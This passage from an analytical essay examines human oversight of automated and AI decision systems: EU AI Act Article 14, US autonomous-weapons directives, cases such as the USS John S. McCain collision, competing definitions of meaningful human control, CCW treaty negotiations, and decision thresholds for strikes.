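- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Organisations that use a high-risk system must also assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. The latest dates it proposed were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 for the two groups, respectively, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally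 agreed to make these the fixed dates.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22, although Article 22 appears to demand closer human involvement. As worded, Article 22 concerns whether a human was part of the decision chain, so someone who approves every case without reading it can satisfy it. That person would not satisfy Article 14, which concerns whether the human can be effective and so calls for what Baum and Laux define as a human overseer.

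The contrast is useful but too sharp. The guidelines on Article 22 already reject token involvement, so the difference is more in the wording than in how the authorities interpret it. Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. The two articles protect people at different points, since Article 22 lets an individual challenge a particular decision, while Article 14 mostly imposes duties on the system's maker.

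Compliance with Article 14 could also be reduced to paperwork. A company might file a training certificate and a photograph of the stop button as evidence of effective oversight. Baum and Laux acknowledge that regulators have no agreed measure of "safe enough" for testing effectiveness. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, object that current rules rely on people already being able to oversee AI and provide no way to develop that ability. This is somewhat unfair to the AI Act, which does call for training, but telling overseers about automation bias, as Article 14 requires, doesn't reliably prevent it. Xie and Cullen want schools and professional courses to teach oversight as a skill, but offer no data yet on whether that would work.

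### What American military rules require

The AI Act exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop.

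The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that judgment over the use of force requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander who chose where and when an autonomous weapon would operate might therefore satisfy the rule without seeing any of its targets. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment can vary between weapons and even between functions of one weapon.

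This wording avoids one kind of empty procedure because it does not require an operator to sign for every shot. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need, and a recent law requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. However, it is hard to prove that anyone has breached a flexible standard.

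The directive's review covers only weapons, so the Maven Smart System can nominate targets without it. DiNapoli calls the lack of rules for AI in target development a regulatory gap. The law of war and the military's targeting procedures still apply to each strike, but neither tests the software the way the directive's review tests a weapon. The directive's definitions add to the problem because they class a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets "that have been selected by a human operator". An officer who approves an entry on a machine's list has presumably selected that target.

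These terms come from the 2023 text of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by early September. The memorandum prescribes no new level of human judgment, but it requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition describes a person on the loop rather than in it. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to express concern about a rapid rewrite and ask what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

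The military's targeting doctrine had already moved in this direction. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision, which Bloomberg later obtained. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg's report as carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That can be consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing present practice, but the word "critical" lets the department decide which decisions count as critical.

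The nuclear rule was more specific, and it has probably lapsed. It forbade agencies to remove a human "in the loop" from critical nuclear decisions, and it was part of a 2024 White House framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's order on AI. NSPM-11 rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance", which probably includes the framework, though NSPM-11 does not name it. A classified annex that NSPM-11 ordered could contain a replacement.

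Some protection remains in law. The annual defence act passed in December 2024 states as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill, approved by a Senate committee in June 2026, that would go further and prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It was uncertain whether Congress would pass the bill. The ban would be stricter but would cover less than the 2024 rule, which also protected the human role in informing the president. Under the ban alone, AI could produce the warning on which a president decides to launch.

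### Who takes the blame

An organisation that relies on a person's sign-off can also name that person to investigators. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over the system, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

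The collision of the *John S. McCain* shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility. Shortly before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer was approaching the busy Singapore Strait. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed, and ordered a sailor at the next console to take over the speed. While transferring speed control on a touch screen, the sailors accidentally transferred the steering too. The helmsman reported a loss of steering, although it was working from the other console.

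The rudder had returned to its central position during the transfer, and the ship began to turn left. When the captain ordered the crew to slow down, the sailor with the speed controls slowed only one of the two propellers, because the controls for each were working separately. This made the ship turn faster towards the tanker. The ships collided about three minutes after the transfer.

The Navy's 2017 report blamed the crew for losing awareness of the situation and knowing too little about the steering system. In 2018, after the Navy had dropped the homicide charge, the captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the system pleaded guilty to the same offense. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board instead named the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause, because it had led to insufficient training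 and inadequate procedures. The Board also faulted the touch-screen design, and the Navy later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

The captain was partly at fault because he delayed calling more experienced sailors to the bridge, against the advice of senior officers on board. The consequences also reached beyond the ship, and the Navy removed the admiral in command of the Seventh Fleet two days after the collision. Elish's term fits the sailors at the consoles better, because they had little training on the screens and no say in the design, yet their mistakes were the most visible part of the accident.

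The supervisor's fault was clearer in a 2018 crash in Arizona. An Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road, while the person supervising the car was looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The safety board mainly blamed the supervisor's inattention, but it also faulted Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had previously cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Blaming the supervisor was fair, but punishing one person would not correct a staffing decision that made inattention more dangerous.

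New rules can assign responsibility in advance. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 makes software developers "fully accountable" for code they generate or modify with AI. A human must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. The guidance also requires testing and a record of the models, versions and significant datasets used, which should help to trace a fault to its source. Full accountability is reasonable for a developer who can reject a change and has time to study it, but a developer who must approve hundreds of changes before a deadline would bear the same responsibility with much less control.

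### What a required procedure does well

One serious argument for required procedures is that auditors can check them. Auditors cannot observe whether a doctor thought carefully, but they can see whether the doctor signed, when, and how long the file was open. ProPublica could report the 1.2-second review time only because Cigna's process left records of doctors' reviews, which would not have existed if the software had issued denials by itself.

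A required review also creates a delay in which colleagues can raise concerns and a manager can cancel an order, even if the reviewer rarely objects. The prospect of review may discourage people from submitting weak cases, a benefit that would not show up in the number of rejections. Procedure also assigns duties. If a rule names the officer who must approve a strike, nobody can later claim that everyone thought someone else was checking, and the officer has formal grounds for refusing.

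Surgical checklists offer a test of how much a procedure achieves when an authority simply requires it. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals worldwide that introduced a safety checklist with training and local support. When the Canadian province of Ontario pressed its hospitals to adopt checklists, the hospitals reported almost complete compliance, which by itself would have suggested success. But David Urbach and colleagues found in 2014 that the death rate had fallen only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could have been due to chance. Both studies compared patients before and after, so other changes may have affected the results, and the Ontario hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent.

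An equivalent of Urbach's study for an AI system would record what happens after each sign-off, including errors reviewers missed and correct outputs they overturned. The Senate committee's draft would go some way towards this. As Liang describes it, the military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for checking that weapons work as expected, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

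## What makes human control meaningful

The best-known attempt to define when a person's sign-off amounts to control is "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The group wanted international law to require meaningful human control over individual attacks, a stricter demand than control over a weapon in general. In a 2014 paper for a United Nations meeting of experts, it described a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else about the attack. That person is in the loop, since the weapon can't fire unless they press the button, but Article 36 said this was not enough control.

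Many governments adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute this partly to its "constructive ambiguity". Diplomats could support human control without agreeing on which weapons counted as autonomous, a question that had held them up for years. But they could also support it without agreeing on what it required.

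### Four definitions

DiNapoli collects four definitions, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, a network of academics), the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, Article 36, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

| Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| ICRAC (2014) | The commander is fully aware of the situation in the target area and can react to changes, thinks actively about the attack with enough time to deliberate, and can quickly suspend or abort it |
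| Horowitz and Scharre (2015) | Operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; good design, testing and training give them effective control |
| Article 36 (2016) | The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent; users have accurate information, can judge and act in time, and have the potential to intervene in time; somebody is accountable |
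| Red Cross (2017) | The weapon is predictable; a person supervises it and can intervene; limits apply to its tasks, targets, surroundings, running time and movement; the operator understands the weapon and its surroundings |

All four exclude the person with the fire button, because each requires the user to know something about the attack. All except Horowitz and Scharre also require that a person be able to intervene once the attack is under way.

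DiNapoli agrees that meaningful human control does not require the ability to intervene. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, yet few people would say that shelling is beyond human control. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries that use autonomous or semi-autonomous defences, and the operator of a gun like C-RAM may have no time to stop a shot. A standard that required the ability to intervene would conflict with what armies already do. DiNapoli thinks this is one reason the United States has repeatedly rejected meaningful human control in international talks, where its officials have tended to equate control with manual control.

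Supporters of the requirement can reply that a gunner chooses where the shell will land, and that it lands soon afterwards. The Harpy NG, an Israeli munition, can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. In that time, Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, the enemy may move a radar next to a school or hospital. The person who launched the Harpy never decided to attack there. The First Additional Protocol also requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and they cannot do that with a weapon that accepts no orders after launch.

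The case for requiring intervention is stronger the longer a weapon operates, and the farther it travels, after the last human decision. For example, it is strong for a munition that searches for hours but weak for a shell.

"Ability to intervene" is also ambiguous. Horowitz and Scharre observe that the operator of a fast defensive system may be unable to prevent a wrong shot but can shut the system down before it fires again. DiNapoli compares this to making popcorn in a microwave, where the cook controls no single kernel but can stop the machine if the popcorn starts to burn. This is a real form of control over the system, though it does nothing for whoever is in the path of the first wrong shot. (The ethicist Nathan Wood goes further than DiNapoli and defends some weapons that nobody supervises at all.)

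DiNapoli's own test is that control is generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". How much a person must understand depends on their job. A mortar crew does not need to know Newtonian physics, but an army would hesitate to issue a mortar whose designers did not know how it worked. The means of control can also vary with the situation. A father may let his four-year-old walk ahead on a park path with a few instructions, then take the child's hand at the road.

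It is unclear how well developers must understand an AI system for human control of it to be meaningful. DiNapoli says that an analyst who asks an AI platform for a list of ten targets has only an illusion of control if the platform's developers do not understand how it produces the list. DiNapoli also accepts that thorough testing can supply understanding, much as Kepler described the motion of the planets decades before Newton explained it. Developers of large neural networks can seldom explain a particular answer, so requiring such an explanation would exclude most modern AI from targeting, while accepting a good test record may exclude very little.

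### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based a definition of meaningful human control on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. That theory holds that people control their actions if the process that produces those actions responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to systems made up of people and machines, and proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which mentions where a person sits or when they can intervene.

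**Tracking** means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to relevant facts about its surroundings. If those reasons or facts change, the system's behaviour should change accordingly.

**Tracing** means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

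Both conditions can fail even when a human approver is present. Suppose an army's software marks a phone as a fighter's because of its past calls and movements. The fighter gives the phone to his brother, a baker, and the software proposes a strike on whoever is carrying it. An officer listens to a recent call, confirms that the speaker is a man, and approves the strike.

The relevant reason here is that soldiers may attack fighters but must spare civilians. One can test tracking by swapping the fighter for the baker and seeing whether anything changes. The software makes the same proposal because it follows the phone, and the officer's check gives the same result because both brothers are men. The attack does need the officer's approval, but that approval does not depend on whether the target is a fighter or a civilian, so tracking fails.

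Tracing requires examining each person involved. The officer does not know how the software marks phones or how often it is wrong. The engineer knows the error rate but built the tool to give analysts a starting point, and does not know that officers now approve strikes from it in seconds. The commander who ordered this procedure believes that the engineers validated the software for it, and has no access to the test report that would show otherwise. Although the log names the officer, tracing is not satisfied, because none of the three both understands the system and recognises their own responsibility for the strike.

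Fixing one condition does not fix the other. If the commander reads the test report, learns that one mark in ten is wrong and carries on, tracing is satisfied because somebody knowingly bears responsibility, but the strike still kills the baker. If the engineers make the software drop a mark when the voice on the phone changes, tracking improves even though the commander knows no more than before. The reported use of Lavender may be closer to the first case, because the sources for the +972 investigation said the army knew the tool's error rate when it approved the lists for use.

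The two conditions have the advantage that a system can meet them with nobody watching it and fail them with a person approving every output. Tracking can also be partly measured by varying the facts in a test and recording whether the output changes accordingly. But somebody must first decide whose reasons are relevant. The commander in the example wanted speed, and the software and the quick approval served that wish very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven exclude this case by requiring moral reasons, but people can still disagree about what morality requires in a particular case. In war, the law settles some of that disagreement. In a hiring or benefits system, the employer, the applicant and the legislator may all have legitimate reasons that conflict.

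### What the control is for

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that people who call for meaningful human control often don't say what they want it for, and that its purpose should determine its design. She distinguishes five purposes. For a score that predicts whether a prisoner would reoffend if released, the design of human control depends heavily on which of these purposes it serves.

If the purpose of human control is safety and precision, only results count. A parole board should have people review the scores at whatever point reduces errors most, and drop the review if measurements show that it adds errors. Reviewers mainly need to know the common ways the scores go wrong.

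If the purpose is responsibility and accountability, the board needs a named official who knows enough to hold a justified belief about each case. Where that official sits in the process matters less than everyone knowing who it is. Davidovic distinguishes responsibility, which requires a person, from accountability, which may require only a record of why the decision went one way rather than the other. Software might be able to produce that record.

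If human control is meant to serve morality and dignity, a human must take the last step even if this doesn't improve the results. Davidovic writes that on most accounts of dignity in war, a person has to be the final link in the chain that leads to a death. A parole board might apply the same idea by having a member hear the prisoner before deciding.

Democratic engagement and consent would move control away from the board altogether. Prisoners and the public would need enough information to challenge the score and to object to the board using one at all.

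The last purpose is institutional stability, which may require only the appearance of control. Davidovic's example is a backup driver who makes pedestrians trust a self-driving car without making it safer. She leaves open whether that is a good reason to have human control. An institution that acts on this reason has chosen procedural oversight, and its reputation will suffer if people find out that the control was only for show.

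These purposes overlap with the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues identified, but the purposes are reasons for having human control, whereas the roles describe what the person in the loop does. The purposes also partly explain the disagreement over intervention. Horowitz and Scharre ask whether an attack will be lawful, which good testing and planning may ensure. Campaigners also object to a machine deciding who dies, and testing cannot resolve that objection.

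### Fitting the control to the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini require human control over weapons to serve three purposes. A person must be able to prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. Control must preserve the conditions for holding someone criminally responsible. Finally, a moral agent must make decisions about human life, and they believe no machine is a moral agent.

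How much control a commander needs depends on what he or she can know. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a commander controls an outcome if it would follow from some order in all relevantly similar situations and would not occur without the order. This condition concerns what a commander's orders can achieve, so it differs from what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking. To rely on such control, the commander has to be confident that the battlefield resembles what he or she expects. This confidence is reasonable on the high seas, but much less so in a city where civilians, soldiers and other machines are moving.

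They therefore reject a single standard for every weapon and propose if-then rules based on the weapon's purpose and targets, where it operates, and how it works. For example, a rule might require only a supervisor with a veto if the weapon defends solely against objects such as rockets and operates in a sufficiently orderly setting. They use the rules to choose among five levels of control, adapted from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

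| Level | Who does what | When the model allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception, such as targets planned in advance, or areas with no civilians |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can abort | By agreed exception, only for defence against objects |
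| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never, unless limits on space and time are so tight that the choice of target is reliably a person's |

Exceptions would need an international agreement, so a weapon not covered by one would stay at levels 1 and 2. Loitering, machine learning and swarming all make a weapon harder to predict, which counts against an exception.

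A homing missile that locks on to a tank the operator has picked is at level 1. Amoroso and Tamburrini also put a salvo at level 1 if its missiles divide a specific line of tanks among themselves, because the person chose the line. The British Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches a designated area and picks a target there, and they would not make an exception for that mode. An earlier Brimstone that worked only in this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person select targets with a laser.

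The model is easier to apply than a bare demand for meaningful control, because a lawyer could look up a weapon and find what level of control it requires. Its weak point is level 2, where a person chooses among targets that software suggests. This counts as strong control and needs no special permission, although the person can never recover what the software left out. Amoroso and Tamburrini require training in the system's limits and interfaces that give operators understandable information about its processing and reasons. But they set no conditions on who ranks the list or how long the operator has to study it, so an officer who picks ten names from a list of a hundred in five minutes is still at level 2.

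The default is also politically ambitious. Defences such as the American Phalanx gun, which can fire at incoming missiles under supervision, would be in breach until other states agreed to an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that negotiating such exceptions would make a treaty more attractive to military powers. But the negotiations could also give rivals a say over each other's defences, which may put those powers off.

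### Whether the phrase is too vague

The legal scholar Brian Cox objects that "meaningful human control" is not precise enough for a rule that states must not break. DiNapoli replies with an argument from the lawyer Charlie Trumbull that the law of war already relies on loose standards. For example, attackers must take "all feasible precautions", and state practice gradually clarifies what that means. DiNapoli also compares the phrase "meaningful human control" to the "reasonable person" of accident law, and agrees with Crootof that its imprecision is a strength.

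In accident law, judges clarified the "reasonable person" standard by deciding many cases in public. But courts rarely examine individual military strikes, and armies keep their targeting records secret, so practice may not make "meaningful human control" any clearer than it was in 2013.

The phrase still has some content despite this objection, because all the definitions, and DiNapoli's test, exclude the person with the fire button. The definitions disagree about cases that are easy to specify. One is a missile that an officer locks on to an enemy tank after careful study, and that accepts no orders once launched. It meets Horowitz and Scharre's definition if the testing and training were good, but fails ICRAC's because nobody can abort the attack. A treaty could settle that point in one sentence. The phrase is too vague to be a whole rule, but it can work as a heading over specific duties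 about time, information, testing and the power to abort.

### Whether a system can reshape its controllers

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that meaningful human control over such systems is possible at all. Part of Schwarz's 2018 argument concerns familiar limits, such as deference to machines and lack of time. The more fundamental part is that operators who work inside a system come to see the situation in its terms, as a stream of ranked targets to process at the system's pace. The system therefore partly shapes the judgment that is supposed to control it, so giving the operator more authority would not help.

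DiNapoli answers the sceptics by comparing the human to an orchestral conductor, who controls the performance without being able to play every instrument. This is a good reply to the claim that people cannot control a machine that processes more data than they can, but it does not answer Schwarz's point. Conductors can judge a performance against a score, with an ear trained on other orchestras. An officer who has only ever seen a battlefield through one targeting system has no such independent standard. Baum and Laux's intensive-care doctor has the same problem, having learned from an alarm system what a dangerous decline looks like.

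Still, maps, radar and military doctrine also shape soldiers' judgment, and soldiers have sometimes overruled all of them. Schwarz's argument holds only if AI shapes judgment more thoroughly than these older tools do. That is plausible for a system that also ranks the options and sets the pace, but it is an empirical claim with little evidence behind it. The drop in the Polish doctors' detection rate suggests that people can lose a skill they hand over to software. But that skill was spotting growths, so the finding is weak evidence about whether officers lose their sense of which attacks are wrong.

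An army could test Schwarz's claim by giving the same cases to officers who trained with a targeting system and officers who trained without it, then comparing what each group refuses. If Schwarz is right, definitions that rest entirely on the operator's understanding are hard to defend, since operators may wrongly feel well informed and in charge. Definitions that also require outside testing and limits on use are less vulnerable to this problem, provided that the people who set the limits do not depend on the same system. Other accounts place control in the chain of command, where officers at several levels judge an operation from different positions.

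### Where the treaty talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, their group of experts agreed on non-binding "elements" for a future instrument.

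Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, outlined measures that require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and that specify how people exercise them. His remarks are recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise control and judgment directly or indirectly. Other measures cover the whole life of a weapon and rest on a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects. That requirement is close to half of DiNapoli's test.

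An earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The American and Turkish delegates described the final wording as "control and human judgment", where "human" qualifies only "judgment". The change may be a concession to the United States, whose directive requires human judgment over the use of force.

The elements apply to weapons capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets themselves, whatever their designers intended. On the group's last day, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained the exclusion for weapons that a person sends against a specific group of targets. It covers a particular formation that the attackers have identified, but not a category of targets within which the weapon decides what to hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw nearly the same line between the salvo and the searching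 Brimstone. Software that only nominates targets does not engage them, so it appears to fall outside the text.

States also disagree about what the wording on control commits them to. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of use. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice, and France said the missing elements included limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

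The Red Cross had feared such cuts, and in August the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the draft's practical measures on human control and called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027. The ICRC also wanted the draft to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It wanted the remaining weapons limited to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Other objects can lose their military role during an attack, so a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may no longer be a military target by the time the weapon finds it.

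Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide on the forms and methods. The United States praised the elements, particularly the passages on control and human judgment. It asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. Both countries oppose a binding treaty.

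Supporters of a treaty wanted the convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, to start negotiations at once. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. Halfway through the conference, the coalition counted the supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

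On 21 November, the parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The parties settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", the conference's president said, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, which relayed a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

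Those states could also negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in the 1990s when states in the same convention would not agree to one. A separate treaty would not need the consent of the United States or Russia, but it would not bind them either. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving the talks outside the convention, because splitting them between several forums could deepen the divisions among states.

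## Control exercised before a system is used

Under Horowitz and Scharre's definition, people can exercise control through design, testing and training, even if nobody can intervene after launch. Several writers go further and treat setting limits beforehand as the main act of control. These limits include the kinds of target a system may attack, the area and hours in which it may operate, how certain an identification must be before an attack, and the tests the system must pass before anyone approves it for use. Baum and Laux call some of this anticipatory on-the-loop control. Writers who put these limits first hold that last-moment approval adds little to a well-designed system and cannot make up for poor design.

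### The white van

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the management professor Michael Santoro argues that last-minute override is least reliable where people most want it. Santoro accepts that human oversight can work as a backstop in traffic management or routine policing, where people can see an error and reconsider the decision. In combat, operators must decide quickly on poor information, and they often cannot undo the result.

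Suppose a report links a threat to a white van, and soldiers have little other information. When a white van appears, it may be carrying explosives or furniture. An operator would look at how it moves, the time of day, how close it is to known threats and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. Santoro disputes the standard argument that nobody can codify this judgement, replying that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the person is relying on intuition, which stress and fatigue distort.

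In Santoro's scheme, people set the limits beforehand and then watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, instead of questioning each attack. Critics object that combat is too varied for a model to learn. Santoro thinks this objection applies equally to the operator, who faces the same unfamiliar situation with less capacity to process data.

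A US missile strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 partly supports this. US forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that they expected Islamic State to use in an attack. They followed one for about eight hours and then destroyed it, killing an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Air Force inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, which led people to read ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. But the inspector general also found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch. A person who noticed the child could have stopped the strike, which a model that scored only the car's movements could not have done.

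Santoro's argument is therefore strongest when the operator has no more information than the system, a condition Santoro states explicitly. It is weaker when a person can look again, ask somebody or notice something nobody thought to include. The article also has no data on how well any actual system would handle the van.

### Choosing the threshold

Any rule for the van must balance the risk of attacking a harmless van against the risk of sparing a dangerous one. Santoro says that doctrine, rules of engagement and accountable leaders should set this balance in advance. The article gives no formula, but standard decision theory does. Let *p* be the probability that the van is a threat, and let *w* be how many times worse a wrongful strike is than a missed threat.

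expected harm of striking = (1 − p) × w

expected harm of holding fire = p × 1

Striking does less expected harm only if p is greater than w/(w + 1).

| A wrongful strike counts as | Strike only if the probability of a threat is above |
|---|---|
| as bad as a missed threat | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 90% |
| 99 times as bad | 99% |
| 999 times as bad | 99.9% |

Suppose a van has a 95% probability of being a threat. If a mistaken strike is weighted as 9 times as harmful as mistakenly holding fire, the expected harm is 0.45 for striking and 0.95 for holding fire, so the rule is to strike. With the same van and evidence but a weight of 99, the expected harm of striking rises to 4.95 and the rule is to hold fire.

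A person has to decide how bad a wrongful strike is compared with a missed threat. Software can estimate the probability that a van is a threat, but data about vans can't show how bad it is to kill a family by mistake. Anyone who sets a threshold for striking makes this choice, even if they don't realise it. An engineer who leaves a default threshold of 80% in place has in effect decided that a wrongful strike is only four times as bad as a missed threat.

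A single weight greatly simplifies the problem. The harm of a wrongful strike depends on how many people are in the van, and the harm of a missed threat depends on what the van could reach. Watching for another ten minutes may be better than either striking or leaving the van alone. The First Additional Protocol also limits the choice of threshold, because it requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian. It gives no percentage, but a threshold close to 50% would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

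### Where the method breaks

The threshold protects people only if the probabilities are right, and they can become wrong when conditions change. Suppose the software looks for cues that are 20 times as common among dangerous vans as among harmless ones, and half the vans in its test data were dangerous. A van with the cues then has about a 95% chance of being dangerous. If forces take the software to a town where only one white van in 50 is dangerous, that chance falls to about 29%. The cues are as informative as before, but there are many more harmless vans.

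The software will keep reporting 95% for these vans unless somebody corrects the starting assumption. With a 90% threshold it would attack them, and about seven in ten would be harmless. A 99% threshold would prevent these attacks, so a strict threshold also gives some protection against bad estimates.

An operator cannot tell from one van whether the software's 95% rating is accurate. Somebody has to find out what was in the vans given that rating and check that about 95% of them were dangerous. In war this is slow and often impossible. The Pentagon took 19 days to admit that the Kabul strike was a mistake, and did so after journalists had investigated it.

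The other problem is that a program can repeat the same error in every case it judges. If 100 soldiers each judge one harmless van, and each has an independent 5% chance of attacking it, they will make five wrongful attacks on average, with about a 3% chance of ten or more. If one program judges all 100 vans, and has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that makes it wrong about every one, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance of 100 wrongful attacks.

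Soldiers' errors are not fully independent either, since a unit shares its briefings and databases. A shared program also has the advantage that one correction fixes every copy. Santoro's monitors could catch a repeated error if they learn the outcomes quickly enough. Designers can help by limiting how many attacks a system may make before people examine the results.

### Weapons as extensions of the user's will

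Under Santoro's approach, a person keeps watching the system. Wood (2026), an ethicist who defends some unsupervised weapons, argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can control a weapon even if nobody can guide or stop it after launch. Armies may soon want such weapons. According to NDTV, the revised US targeting doctrine that Bloomberg obtained contains a warning that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

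Wood describes three ways to limit what an AI-enabled weapon can do. Its hardware sets some limits, since a drone with one grenade cannot bring down a large building and one with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away. Users choose where and when to launch it. They also set its targeting parameters, for example by requiring several sensors to agree, raising the confidence it needs to attack, or loading a list of markings that identify what it must not attack.

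Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its user would keep it away from construction sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when tanks are still out but farmers are unlikely to be. If the user orders it to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, each attack follows from that order. Using a distinction from Sean Welsh, Wood holds that what matters is human control of the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, even if they are absent from the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them.

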